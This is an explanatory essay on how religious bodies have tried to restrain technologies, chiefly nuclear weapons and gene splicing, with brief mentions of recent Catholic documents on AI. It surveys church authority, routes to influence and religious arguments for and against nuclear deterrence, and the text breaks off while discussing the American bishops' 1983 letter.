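# How religious traditions have shaped restraint on technology, and what they offer on AI

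## How can a religious body restrain a technology?

Since 1945 religious bodies have tried to limit nuclear weapons, landmines, genetic engineering and human cloning, and they now speak on artificial intelligence (AI). A religious body is an organisation that speaks or acts for a faith, such as a church, a bishops' conference, a rabbinic committee, a council of Muslim jurists or a faith-based charity. Restraint means deciding not to build, hold or use a technology, or to do so only within limits. Religious bodies have not always wanted restraint. Some defended nuclear weapons as a deterrent, and many welcomed gene therapy. Almost none of them can give orders to a government or a company, so any influence they have is usually indirect.

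In June 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that an inventor could patent a living bacterium. Days later, the heads of the United States Catholic Conference, the Synagogue Council of America and the mainly Protestant National Council of Churches wrote to President Jimmy Carter. They warned that no government body was adequately overseeing gene splicing, the technique of cutting DNA and joining in a piece from another organism. In November 1982 the President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine published a 126-page report, *Splicing Life*. The Commission's chairman, Morris Abram, told President Ronald Reagan that the letter had prompted the study, which lay outside the Commission's legal mandate.

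### Who speaks for a faith

The three letter-writers had no power to give churchgoers orders. Other religious authorities do, at least on paper, and the Catholic Church has the most detailed system for ranking its teachings. An encyclical, a formal teaching letter from a pope, ranks near the top. Catholics who take up certain church offices recite a profession of faith, published by the Holy See (the church's central government), in which they accept papal teaching with "religious submission of will and intellect". This is a strong commitment, though weaker than the faith Catholics give to the creed. Notes from Vatican departments rank lower, including *Antiqua et nova*, the note on AI that two departments issued in January 2025. Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on the same subject, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. According to one commentary, it differed from the note mainly in its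 scope and authority.

A bishops' conference, the assembly of a country's Catholic bishops, speaks through pastoral letters. In 1983 the American conference, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops, issued *The Challenge of Peace*, a letter on nuclear weapons which stated that not everything in it had the same authority. Universal principles, such as the ban on attacking civilians, bound everyone. Applications to particular cases, such as the bishops' view that NATO should move toward a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, were "not binding in conscience", though the bishops expected Catholics to take them seriously.

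Pope John Paul II later set a rule for all bishops' conferences in *Apostolos Suos* (1998). A conference's doctrinal declaration counts as authoritative teaching only if every bishop approves it, or if at least two thirds do and Rome then approves it too. The American letter had passed by 238 votes to 9, according to Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms*, so under the later rule the nine dissenting votes would have made Rome's approval necessary. An essayist in the Jesuit magazine America asked in 2024 whether Catholics might not be more willing to trust something that 200 or 300 bishops taught together. A lopsided vote may therefore do more to persuade Catholics than the text's legal status does.

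Most Protestant churches put questions about technology to a synod or assembly of clergy and lay members. Its vote sets the church's public position and directs its staff, but members may disagree. The Westminster Confession, the Presbyterians' seventeenth-century statement of belief, warns that synods can err and treats their decisions as a help to faith rather than its rule. In 1979, as the Presbyterian Mission Agency recounts, a Presbyterian General Assembly endorsed "Choose Life", a statement on the arms race that American and Soviet church representatives wrote together. The endorsement gave church staff a position to argue from but did not oblige a Presbyterian engineer to leave a missile plant. Councils of churches are more distant from individual believers. The National Council of Churches (1986) addressed its statement on genetic engineering to its member churches, other religious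 bodies, and people in science, medical ethics, commerce and government, but had no authority over any of them.

Each Orthodox church governs itself through its own synod of bishops, so no one person or body speaks for all of them. A synod's decision still carries weight within its own church. In 2000, the bishops of the Russian Orthodox Church adopted a long document of social teaching that covers cloning and genetic medicine, among other subjects.

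Jewish and Muslim authorities work more by answering questions. A rabbinic responsum is a written reply to a question of Jewish law. Under Orthodox custom, the person who asked should follow the ruling, while others need give it only as much weight as they give its author. In the American Conservative movement, which is between Orthodoxy and Reform, a law committee votes on responsa and may approve two that contradict each other, leaving the local rabbi to choose. Reform rabbis treat responsa as advice.

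A fatwa is a Muslim jurist's formal opinion on a point of Islamic law, not the death sentence or decree that English speakers often take it to mean. Unlike a judge's verdict, it is ordinarily not binding, and a Sunni Muslim who dislikes one may consult another jurist. Most Shia Muslims, however, choose a senior jurist to follow and regard his rulings as binding. Buddhists have no common authority over lay people. Monks and nuns live under a monastic code, and lay movements such as the Japanese-based Soka Gakkai speak for their own members.

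Formal authority is a poor predictor of obedience. In 1968 Pope Paul VI condemned artificial contraception in an encyclical, about as authoritative a document as the Catholic Church normally issues. Catholic couples could refuse contraception without anyone else's help, yet American Catholic women went on to use it at much the same rate as other American women. Even a binding teaching has to persuade people, so an advisory statement that persuades them may achieve more than a binding one that doesn't.

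### Five routes to influence

The most familiar way for a religious body to restrain a technology is to shape its members' opinions. Believers vote, pay taxes, serve in armies and work in laboratories, and a religious body can reach them weekly through sermons, schools and study groups without any official's permission. The American bishops wrote mainly for Catholics but also hoped to contribute to the wider public debate. They backed legal provision for conscientious objectors, people who refuse military service on moral grounds, which is a form of restraint that individuals can exercise. This approach is limited because members also hear from many others, including their political parties.

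Religious bodies also join campaigns that secular groups lead or help lead. The World Council of Churches, the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi and Soka Gakkai's international arm were partners in the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. Churches bring what a new campaign lacks, such as branches in many countries and staff who have treated a weapon's victims. But it is hard to tell how much each member contributed to a coalition's success, and a religious partner may have done a great deal or only lent its name.

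The Holy See is the only religious body that can act as a state. It sends and receives ambassadors, takes part in diplomatic conferences and signs treaties in its own right. It ratified the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons on the day the treaty opened for signature. Other religious bodies attend such conferences as observers or as part of a campaign's delegation. Iran's constitution gives the highest office to a Shia jurist, but its diplomats represent a country, not a faith. The Holy See's position also has a limit, since it has no nuclear weapons or arms industry and so gives up nothing material by renouncing nuclear weapons.

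The 1980 letter took another route, which is to prompt an official inquiry or testify to one. Whitesides (2009), in *Religion, Genetics, and the Evolving American Experiment with Bioethics*, describes earlier testimony at Senate hearings in 1968. The Reverend Kenneth Vaux asked what it would profit humanity to gain the world and lose its soul, while the heart surgeon Christiaan Barnard told senators that the public was not qualified to make decisions about research. However, Whitesides draws on the sociologist John Evans, who argued that religious critics had to translate their concerns into a neutral policy language, a "Moral Esperanto", and lost most of their force in doing so. For example, a worry about whether people should remake human nature becomes a worry about laboratory safety, which a committee can settle with better equipment.

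Finally, religious thinkers can supply words and distinctions that lawmakers adopt. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions outlaws attacks on civilians, as well as attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage. Christian moralists had worked out similar rules centuries earlier. This may be the most lasting kind of influence, but it is the hardest to trace because religious ideas are usually written into law without their theology. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) opens by recognizing human dignity. Its drafters included religious thinkers such as the Lebanese philosopher Charles Malik, but the delegates rejected proposals to mention God.

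### Restraint inside a community

All five routes aim at people or institutions that the religious body does not control. The Amish, a Christian group of Swiss and German descent who live mostly in rural North America, instead restrain themselves. An Amish church district usually has a few dozen families. Twice a year, before communion, its baptised members review the *Ordnung*, the district's largely unwritten rules, including those on which devices members may own. They consider how a device will affect family and neighbourhood life. Many districts therefore forbid a telephone in the house but allow a shared one in a shed down the lane, and forbid owning a car but allow hiring a driver. Rules differ between districts and change over time. Members who persistently break them face shunning, in which others limit social contact with them.

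The Amish probably have the most effective religious restraint on technology, but it works only under narrow conditions. Members choose baptism as adults, they know one another, and a neighbour can see a power line running to a house. The Amish have also never tried to stop anyone else from making telephones, but a church that objects to nuclear weapons or heritable changes to human genes achieves little if it only abstains from them itself.

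### Four moral concepts

Most religious arguments about technology draw on a few ideas. Two of them come from the just war tradition, the body of moral rules on when a state may go to war and how it may fight.

Discrimination is the rule that nobody may ever deliberately attack civilians. Burning a city to break its people's will violates the rule, even if the fire shortens the war.

Proportionality requires that an act's harm not outweigh the good it can reasonably achieve. Bursting a dam to kill one sniper fails this test because of the harm to farmers downstream, although nobody was aiming at them. The American bishops stressed that even a purely defensive response to an unjust attack can fail it.

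The doctrine of double effect distinguishes harm that a person intends from harm that the person only foresees. Catholic moralists, who trace the idea to Thomas Aquinas on killing in self-defence, permit an act with a bad side effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent wants the harm neither as an end nor as a means, and the good is important enough to justify the harm. A doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to stop the pain, knowing that it might shorten the patient's life, but may not give it in order to kill. Critics object that the patient is dead either way. Defenders reply that the two doctors have different aims, since a doctor who meant only to stop the pain would be glad if the patient survived, while one who meant to kill would give another dose.

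Human dignity is the worth every person has regardless of ability or usefulness. A patient in a coma has as much of it as a surgeon. In Jewish and Christian thought, it rests on the belief that God made human beings in his own image, and it limits how anyone may treat a person, however much others would benefit from breaking that limit.

### What would count as evidence of influence

Religious bodies have reason to claim influence, and politicians sometimes have reason to credit them. Four kinds of evidence help in judging such claims.

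Timing is the weakest evidence that a religious statement influenced a decision. A statement made after a decision cannot have caused it, but one made before may have had no effect. Sources can also disagree about the dates. Whitesides dates the Supreme Court's patent ruling to 25 June 1980 and the church leaders' letter to three days later, but the letter printed by the President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine is dated 20 June and already refers to the ruling.

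Where opinion polls exist, a much better method is to compare the people a religious body addressed with those it did not. Suppose that in the year after a pastoral letter, support for an arms freeze rises by 12 points among Catholics and by 10 points among everyone else. Whatever moved the others probably moved Catholics too, so the letter may account for only about 2 of the 12 points. This comparison understates the letter's effect if other people also read about the letter in the newspapers, and overstates it if Catholic opinion was already shifting faster for some other reason.

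The best documents for showing that officials responded are those in which they explain their reasons at the time. Abram's covering letter is strong evidence of this kind, though not quite disinterested, because a commission that steps outside its mandate has good reason to point to whoever asked it to. Abram also noted that the president's science adviser had urged the study, so the request passed through at least one official who could have dropped it.

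The hardest question is whether the outcome was likely anyway. By 1980 there was already plenty of concern about gene splicing without the churches' help. Scientists had called for a pause on some experiments in 1974, and members of one Congress in the late 1970s introduced 16 bills on the research, none of which passed. But the Commission found in 1980 that no single agency was responsible for the wider questions and that the government's coordinating committee had stopped providing leadership. A study might have come eventually, though the letter plausibly determined when it happened and which panel did it. Whitesides suspects another cause, that Carter could not risk offending religious voters months before an election against Reagan. If so, that hardly counts against the churches' influence, because fear of their members' votes is one source of it.

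Each outcome should be judged separately. The three associations got the inquiry they asked for, but the Commission concluded that public fears of scientists remaking human beings were exaggerated.

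## What have religious thinkers argued about nuclear weapons?

No religious body took a position on nuclear weapons until one had destroyed a city, whereas the church leaders who wrote to President Carter about gene splicing feared what it might lead to. On 9 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Hiroshima and the same day as Nagasaki, Samuel Cavert telegraphed President Harry Truman. Cavert was general secretary of the Federal Council of Churches, the main association of American Protestant churches. *Messages between Cavert and Truman* (1945) records his objections that atomic bombs destroyed indiscriminately and that using them set a dangerous precedent. Truman replied that he was disturbed too, but that Japan had attacked without warning and murdered prisoners, and that one has to treat a beast as a beast.

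Time's *Doubts & Fears* quoted a warning from the lawyer John Foster Dulles, who chaired one of the Federal Council's commissions, and the Methodist bishop Bromley Oxnam. They said that if a "professedly Christian nation" felt free to use atomic energy in this way, people elsewhere would accept that verdict. In 1954 Dulles, by then secretary of state, announced that the United States would rely on "massive retaliatory power" to deter its enemies.

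The Federal Council appointed a commission of theologians, which reported in *Atomic Warfare and the Christian Faith* (1946). They called the bombings "morally indefensible" and confessed to a grievous sin against God's laws and the people of Japan. One of them, the Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, defended the report in an *Editorial Note* (1946) against Christians who thought it wrong to express guilt toward a defeated enemy. He answered that Americans had been right to fight for justice but had done evil in doing so. He wanted the country to promise never to use the bomb first and to destroy its stockpile as proof of good faith.

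The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The next year a second Federal Council commission, again with Niebuhr as a member, concluded that giving up atomic weapons would leave the non-Communist world without an adequate defence, and that retaliating in kind could be justifiable. The Vatican's newspaper endorsed Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, Time reported, while the Protestants on the Federal Council's executive committee could not agree. The Jesuit Edmund Walsh told Time, in *How About the Bomb*, that the United States could justly use the bomb first if it had sound reason to believe that an attack was ready.

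### Elizabeth Anscombe and the Second Vatican Council

In 1956 Oxford University gave Truman an honorary degree over the protest of Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher who taught there. In her pamphlet *Mr Truman's Degree*, she argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. The usual defence of the atomic bombings of Japan was that they had made an invasion unnecessary and so saved lives. Anscombe replied that an invasion had seemed necessary only because the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender, and that murder would have been wrong even if there had been no other way to avoid invading.

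Anscombe was not a pacifist. She used "innocent" to mean people who are neither fighting nor supplying fighters with the means to fight, rather than people who are blameless. A farmer is innocent in this sense even if soldiers may eat his wheat.

The Catholic Church took the same position on cities at the Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops. In *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), the bishops condemned any act of war that aimed indiscriminately to destroy whole cities with their inhabitants, calling it a crime against God and humanity. They did not condemn the possession of nuclear weapons. They noted that many people thought stockpiles preserved "peace of a sort" by deterring attack, and added that an arms race was no safe path to real peace. According to the Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *Introduction to Texts of the Catholic Church*, they deliberately went no further.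 Several American bishops had campaigned in the council's last days against a draft that they thought condemned possession.

### The argument against deterrence

If destroying a city is always wrong, it is natural to ask whether a government may threaten to do it. The threat is the basis of deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. The best-known religious argument against nuclear deterrence runs as follows:

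1. It is always wrong to kill innocent people deliberately.
2. If it would be wrong to do something, it is wrong to intend to do it, even on a condition that may never arise.
3. Nuclear deterrence requires a conditional intention to kill innocent people deliberately.
4. Therefore nuclear deterrence is wrong, even if it succeeds and nobody ever fires a weapon.

Most religious thinkers accept that deliberately killing the innocent is always wrong, often citing Paul's rejection in Romans of doing evil so that good may come. Others allow exceptions in an extreme emergency. The Jewish political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that Britain could justly bomb German cities while a Nazi victory seemed imminent, and that nuclear deterrence puts countries in such an emergency permanently. He still thought deterrence was a bad way to prevent nuclear war and wanted governments to look for another.

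Philosophers call the claim about intentions the wrongful intentions principle. To see why it is plausible, suppose a man resolves to kill his business partner if the partner refuses to sign a contract. The partner signs, and nobody gets hurt. Most people would still say the man had done something seriously wrong, because he had made up his mind to murder. Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* describes forming an intention as committing oneself in certain ways, although one can later give the intention up. A government that intends to retaliate has likewise committed itself, which is more than predicting its own behaviour.

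Some opponents of deterrence also criticize the argument. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan calls it the most familiar moral objection to the policy and rejects it, but he holds that other moral arguments against deterrence are strong.

### Could the threat be a bluff?

One reply is that a government can deter without intending to kill anyone. It could build the missiles, announce that it would fire them and privately resolve never to do so. The enemy cannot be sure, so the threat still works.

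A single leader could perhaps bluff by secretly resolving never to launch, but a nuclear force depends on thousands of people. Officers choose targets, crews rehearse launches and commanders remove anyone who might refuse an order. A submarine officer who has agreed to fire when told to is not bluffing, even if the president is. The next president may also not have made the same resolution. Bullert (1989), in *Catholic Bishops and Strategic Defense*, adds that a bluff is a kind of deceit, which the same moralists usually condemn.

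A subtler version of the argument is that deterrence requires no decision about whether to use the weapons. They exist, a victim of attack might use them in anger, and an enemy who knows this will be careful. Strategists call this existential deterrence. The effect is real, since an enemy must fear the arsenal itself as well as its owner's declared policy. But somebody has to maintain the arsenal and train people to use it, which they could hardly do without plans for using it.

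### Could the missiles be aimed only at soldiers?

Paul Ramsey, a Methodist theologian at Princeton University, accepted that it is wrong to attack a city or threaten to. He proposed aiming nuclear weapons only at military forces. An enemy would know that a nuclear attack on its bases would also kill huge numbers of civilians nearby, and fear of those deaths would deter it. Ramsey argued that, under the doctrine of double effect, a government could benefit from this fear without intending the deaths. He wrote that "a threat of something disproportionate is not always a disproportionate threat," because the threat produces only fear, while the attack itself would cause the deaths.

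Gregory Reichberg, a peace researcher, gives the main objection to defending nuclear deterrence by double effect in his chapter of Nebel and Reichberg (2015), *Nuclear Deterrence*. Double effect can excuse side effects only if the intended act is itself permissible. Reichberg thinks that almost any realistic nuclear attack on an army would be wrong in itself, so double effect cannot excuse the civilian deaths. He also notes that whoever makes the threat must be willing to cause those deaths if deterrence fails.

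Ramsey's threat poses a problem even for those who think that a small nuclear strike on an army could be just. He had an answer to the charge of intending massacre, but his threat deters only because so many civilians would die. If planners reduced civilian deaths enough to make the strikes proportionate, the enemy would have less to fear.

### Kavka's paradox

Gregory Kavka, an American philosopher, argued against the wrongful intentions principle itself. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), he imagined a defender who can prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against innocent people. Kavka agreed that retaliating would be wrong, but argued that forming the intention could still be right.

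Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an attack would kill 10 million of the defender's people, and retaliation would kill 10 million innocent people on the other side without saving anyone. The chance of attack is 10 percent with no threat, 1 percent with a sincere threat, and 3 percent with a bluff, which the enemy may suspect.

| Policy | Chance of attack | Deaths if attacked | Expected deaths |
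|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 10% | 10 million | 1,000,000 |
| Bluff | 3% | 10 million | 300,000 |
| Sincere threat | 1% | 20 million | 200,000 |

The expected deaths are the chance of an attack multiplied by the number it would kill. On these figures, a sincere threat is best, saving an average of 800,000 lives compared with making no threat. But if the attack comes, carrying out the threat would kill 10 million people without saving anyone. Someone who cares only about saving lives should therefore form the intention to retaliate but not act on it.

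The result depends on the real probabilities, which nobody knows. Because retaliation doubles the deaths, a sincere threat lowers expected deaths only if it more than halves the chance of attack. If the chance of attack were only 1.5 percent without a threat, the sincere threat would raise expected deaths from 150,000 to 200,000. A bluff that cut the chance below 2 percent would result in fewer expected deaths than the sincere threat.

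Kavka thought that deterrent intentions differ from ordinary ones. People usually intend to do something because they want to do it or want its results, but a defender wants to have the intention to retaliate so that she never has to act on it. In his view, she need not desire any evil. He also thought that a rational and good person could not form this intention, because she would know there was no good reason to carry it out. To protect the innocent, she might have to make herself a worse person, or perhaps build a system that would retaliate without her.

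The philosopher David Gauthier denied that the intention and the act could be judged separately in this way. He argued that if it is rational to form a deterrent intention, it is also rational to act on it if deterrence fails, because the original calculation already included the consequences of acting. Reichberg accepts the link but reasons from the act back to the intention, arguing that because massive retaliation is plainly wrong, it must be wrong to adopt a policy that commits one to it. Gauthier later wrote that no rational agent could sincerely make an "apocalyptic threat".

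Kavka's example is a serious problem for anyone who judges acts by their results and also accepts the wrongful intentions principle. It is much less of a problem for Anscombe, who had already rejected killing innocent people to save a larger number, and so had no reason to accept that saving more people could justify resolving to kill them. The philosopher David Lewis noted in *Devil's Bargains* that forming the intention might also be wrong for independent reasons, for instance because it is too risky or because a safer deterrent is available.

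### Would giving up the threat make war likelier?

Many defenders of deterrence consider this the decisive question. If one side disarms, the other may attack or dictate terms. People who renounce the threat may then be responsible for the deaths or tyranny that follow.

Three Catholic philosophers, John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez, accepted much of this but still rejected deterrence. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987) they argued that the Western powers really did threaten cities. Despite official statements about military targets, the West still relied on a final threat to destroy Soviet society to stop the Soviet Union from escalating. They said it made no difference if a particular leader was secretly bluffing, because deterrence was a public policy carried out by many people, and its meaning depended on the proposal that officials adopted and citizens supported.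 They concluded that anyone who took part was helping to maintain a threat to kill innocent people.

They then rejected the attempt to settle the matter by counting lives. That would require comparing the risk of nuclear war with the risk of Soviet domination, and they held that no common scale can measure the loss of life against the loss of freedom and justice, so nobody can show that deterrence is the lesser evil. They concluded that the West should give up its nuclear deterrent at once, even if the Soviet Union kept its own, and they admitted that Soviet domination was a likely result.

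This is the most consistent form of the religious argument, and few governments or churches have been willing to follow it. Its weak point is the claim that unlike harms can't be compared. People often compare them roughly, as when a country decides whether to fight an invader, and the just war rule of proportionality requires them to. But a critic who compares the harms of deterrence and disarmament still has to reject the absolute ban on killing the innocent, or show that deterrence does not break it.

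### The Catholic middle position

In a June 1982 message to a United Nations session on disarmament, Pope John Paul II wrote that "in current conditions" deterrence based on balance could still be "judged morally acceptable", provided it was a step toward progressive disarmament and not an end in itself. He added that nobody should be satisfied with this minimum, which always carried a real danger of explosion.

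The following year, the U.S. National Conference of Catholic Bishops applied this judgment to its own government in *The Challenge of Peace*. The bishops ruled out attacks on cities, even in retaliation for attacks on American ones. They could not imagine a situation that would justify starting a nuclear war on any scale. They did not flatly prohibit retaliating with a few weapons against military targets, but they doubted that the exchange would stay small. They asked whether leaders would know what was happening and whether commanders could aim carefully in the middle of the destruction.

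The bishops accepted the wrongful intentions principle and stated that no government may intend to kill the innocent as part of a strategy of deterrence. They avoided condemning American policy because officials assured them that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such. They took this assurance as an answer, at least in principle, to the charge of deliberate killing.

Aiming only at military targets did not settle the question of proportionality. The bishops had learned that American plans listed 60 military targets inside Moscow and 40,000 in the whole Soviet Union. Officials conceded that a large exchange would kill almost as many people as direct attacks on the cities. The bishops concluded that it would be perverse to excuse killing a million people "indirectly" on the grounds that they lived near a military target.

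The bishops gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance" because a balance of forces might both prevent the catastrophe of nuclear war and protect smaller nations' right to independence. Their conditions were that nuclear weapons should exist only to prevent others from using theirs, that the United States should seek enough weapons to deter but not superiority, and that each new weapon should make disarmament more likely. They therefore opposed missiles that were both vulnerable to attack and able to destroy the other side's missiles, since these would be most useful in a first strike.

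The bishops' letter accepted the nuclear arsenal but came close to forbidding every use of it. If a government may not attack cities, strike first or kill a disproportionate number of civilians, there is little it may intend to do with nuclear weapons. Bullert, a conservative critic, thought the bishops' position rested on a bluff. Pax Christi USA, whose members included more than 60 bishops, complained that a 1988 follow-up report failed to condemn deterrence outright.

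Some Protestant churches went further than the Catholic bishops. In 1983 the World Council of Churches declared that making and deploying nuclear weapons, as well as using them, was a crime against humanity. The United Methodist bishops wrote in *In Defense of Creation* (1986) that deterrence could no longer receive the church's blessing, even temporarily. Ramsey, a fellow Methodist, replied in *Speak Up for Just War or Pacifism* that the bishops had condemned deterrence without deciding whether they also rejected war.

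### Religious defenders of deterrence

Michael Novak, a lay Catholic writer, answered the American bishops in *Moral Clarity in the Nuclear Age* (1983). He agreed that preventing nuclear war was a duty, but thought that strategy was a matter of practical judgment on which Catholics could differ. He argued that people who maintain a deterrent do intend to use it in certain circumstances, but that their fundamental purpose is never to have to. He also held that abandoning deterrence would neglect the duty to defend innocent people from an aggressive Soviet Union.

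Novak is right that a deterrent's purpose matters morally, since a government that wants to avoid war differs from one that wants to start it. But a man who threatens to shoot his business partner may also hope he never has to. A good purpose does not remove the intention to kill if the threat fails, and the argument against deterrence is that this intention is wrong.

France had its own nuclear force, and its Catholic bishops took a position similar to Novak's in a November 1983 letter, *Winning the Peace*. "Threat is not use," they wrote, and a country facing the choice between war and surrender could prepare a deterrent to escape both. In Britain, Michael Quinlan, a Catholic and senior defence official, spent years defending nuclear deterrence to fellow Catholics in private letters. *On Nuclear Deterrence*, an article on those letters, names Walter Stein of the Catholic peace movement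 PAX as one of his most effective critics. Quinlan and others argued that stopping a full-scale Soviet invasion of western Europe could justify using smaller nuclear weapons against the invading army, despite the harm to civilians. Reichberg concedes that this is a possible Catholic reading of double effect, if the attack on the army is itself permissible.

Some evangelical Protestants objected to churches campaigning about the bomb more than they defended the bomb itself. In 1957 an editorial in Christianity Today, *Christ and the Atom Bomb*, criticised World Council of Churches leaders for urging an end to nuclear tests. Its writer argued that the early church had preached Christ to sinners and had not passed resolutions to reform people who rejected him.

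The Russian Orthodox Church has defended nuclear weapons more enthusiastically. Soviet scientists designed their first atomic bomb in the closed town of Sarov, on the site of a monastery associated with Saint Seraphim. In 2023 Patriarch Kirill, the head of the church, attributed this to divine providence and said the weapon had kept Russia free and independent. He was giving thanks for that result and did not say when using the weapon might be just.

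### From acceptance to condemnation

The Holy See's tolerance of deterrence had always depended on progress toward disarmament. In 1997 its representative at the United Nations said that keeping deterrence into the next century would hinder peace (Pfeil, 2014). In December 2014 the Holy See circulated a paper, *Nuclear Weapons: Time for Abolition*, at a Vienna conference on the effects of nuclear weapons. Its diplomats argued there that this condition, set in 1982, had not been met, "far from it", and that possession itself was immoral.

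They were partly right about the condition. The world's stockpile had fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 16,000, which is real disarmament by ordinary standards. But no major nuclear power was trying to give up deterrence. The Stimson Center noted that the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan were all modernising their forces.

Even a small yearly risk of nuclear war adds up over time. If the chance of war is 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding it for 50 years is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance of war. A risk that a country might accept for a few years of emergency is therefore much harder to justify as a permanent arrangement.

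The Holy See also questioned whether deterrence worked. It pointed to false alarms and accidents that could have started a war, and to nuclear powers that had suffered conventional and terrorist attacks anyway. New nuclear states made the old balance between two superpowers less relevant. These claims are hard to test, because nobody can observe the same decades without nuclear weapons. The American bishops had already argued in 1983 that the absence of nuclear war does not prove that deterrence prevented it.

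The most important change was in how the Holy See reasoned about intention. It rejected the idea that weapons lie harmlessly in store until someone decides to use them. Deterrence already includes targeting plans, drills, alerts and the screening of operators for conscientious objectors, and officials accept responsibility for firing if it fails. This is a practical form of the conditional-intention argument. This reasoning also makes it harder to claim that the church's view changed only because circumstances did. Nuclear forces already had targeting plans and drills in 1982, so if these make deterrence immoral, it was immoral then too.

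Pope Francis gave more authority to the judgment that possessing nuclear weapons is wrong. On 10 November 2017, at a Vatican meeting on disarmament, he said that people should firmly condemn the threat to use the weapons and "their very possession", and mentioned the risk of an accidental detonation. The Holy See had ratified the new treaty banning nuclear weapons seven weeks earlier. In Hiroshima in 2019, he called possession immoral.

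None of this required any country to disarm alone. Reichberg, who supports the condemnation, writes that unilateral disarmament would invite nuclear blackmail and that the church has always wanted governments to act together. But Finnis, Boyle and Grisez argue that a government ought to abandon any policy involving a standing intention to commit murder, without waiting for others. The Holy See's position makes more sense if possession is a grave wrong that states may need time to end safely, but its officials have not explained how long a government may keep weapons they say it is immoral to possess.

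Pope Leo XIV connected the nuclear debate with artificial intelligence when he presented his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, he said AI "needs to be disarmed" and recalled the church's long work for nuclear disarmament. The encyclical uses the biblical story of Babel, whose builders tried to reach heaven with a tower, to warn about technology that treats people as data or targets. *Waiting for Armageddon* (2020) applies the same story to the atomic bomb.

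### Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist arguments

Rabbis writing about nuclear weapons have usually begun with self-defence. The book of Exodus allows a householder to kill a burglar who breaks in at night, and ancient rabbis explained that such a burglar is presumably ready to kill. In 1962 Immanuel Jakobovits, later Britain's chief rabbi, reasoned that the right of self-defence exists to save the defender's life, so it lapses when using it would destroy both sides. He concluded that a nation whose only choice was between mutual destruction and surrender would have to surrender.

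Michael Broyde, an Orthodox rabbi and law professor, agrees with Jakobovits about using nuclear weapons. He cites a Talmudic passage that he reads as forbidding a war that would kill more than a sixth of the population. But he thinks a government may threaten a nuclear attack that it would be forbidden to carry out, because Jewish law permits deception to save life. This is a religious defence of bluffing, so it raises the same problem about the crews, who must be ready to fire.

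Muslim jurists who favour a nuclear deterrent often cite a verse of the Qur'an (8:60) that tells believers to prepare whatever force they can to frighten their enemies. Opponents cite sayings of the Prophet Muhammad that forbid killing women and children in war and reserve punishment by fire for God. Medieval jurists faced a similar problem in sieges, and many allowed an army to use catapults against a walled city with civilians inside if it had no other way to win.

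In a 2004 essay, Sohail Hashmi, a scholar of Islamic ethics, found that most modern Muslim writers on the subject wanted Muslim states to have nuclear weapons as a deterrent, and perhaps to retaliate in kind. A few defended terrorist use, while others, including Hashmi, rejected the weapons altogether. In 2003 the Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd argued that reciprocity permitted Muslims to kill up to ten million Americans, because he held the United States responsible for that many Muslim deaths. He withdrew the opinion on Saudi television later that year, after his arrest. Ali Khamenei, as Iran's supreme leader, declared nuclear weapons forbidden.

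The argument from reciprocity contradicts the rule that the innocent are never legitimate targets. Most Muslim scholars reject the argument, since one side's crimes do not make the other side's children guilty. The harder disagreement is over deterrence. Its defenders can say that the Qur'anic verse is about frightening an enemy, not killing civilians, but they still face the question of what a state must be ready to do if fear fails.

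Buddhist ethics gives intention a central place. In an early scripture the Buddha identifies karma, the moral force of an action, with intention, so it takes little argument within Buddhism to show that a person can do wrong by resolving to kill. Josei Toda, the second president of Soka Gakkai, made the best-known Buddhist statement on nuclear weapons on 8 September 1957, in a speech to about 50,000 young members at a stadium in Yokohama. He declared that people everywhere had a right to live and that anyone who threatened that right was a devil. He called for the death penalty for anyone who used nuclear weapons, even if they were on the winning side.

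Toda's demand for the death penalty sounds odd from a Buddhist, but his successor, Daisaku Ikeda, explained that Toda opposed capital punishment. In Ikeda's reading, Toda wanted to destroy the belief that victory could ever excuse using nuclear weapons. Toda also said he wanted to go beyond the campaign against nuclear tests and tear out the claws hidden in the depths of the weapons themselves. Ikeda developed this into an objection to deterrence. He wrote in 2009 that the real enemy was a way of thinking that makes people ready to annihilate others they see as a threat or an obstacle.

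The Dalai Lama, the Tibetan Buddhist leader, also favours abolishing nuclear weapons. But when India tested its own in 1998, he objected to other countries pressing India alone to give them up, because he thought it undemocratic for a few nations to keep weapons they denied to everyone else. The Holy See made a similar complaint in 2014, warning that this inequality gave other countries a reason to want the bomb.

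## Did the church campaigns of the 1980s change minds or policy?

The American bishops' 1983 letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, is the best case for testing whether religious arguments about nuclear weapons changed anyone's mind. Survey researchers asked Americans about military spending both before and after the bishops approved the letter. The bishops also wrote it in public, so we can see who tried to influence it and what they achieved.

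### How the bishops wrote the letter

The bishops decided to prepare a letter on war and peace in November 1980, the month Ronald Reagan won the presidency. Archbishop John Roach, the president of their conference, chose a committee of five who disagreed with one another. Thomas Gumbleton led Pax Christi USA, while John O'Connor had been the Navy's chief of chaplains. Gumbleton told Catholic Review decades later that there was "no question" he and O'Connor had been at opposite ends of the spectrum. Joseph Bernardin of Chicago, who was good at compromise, chaired the committee. According to Time's *Bishops and the Bomb*, it held 14 hearings with 36 witnesses, including Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, his predecessor Harold Brown, physicians, biblical scholars and peace protesters.

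The committee finished drafts in June 1982, November 1982 and April 1983, and outsiders argued over each one. Christianity Today reported that Bishop Kenneth Untener of Saginaw, Michigan, distributed 18,000 copies in his diocese, some to Lutherans.

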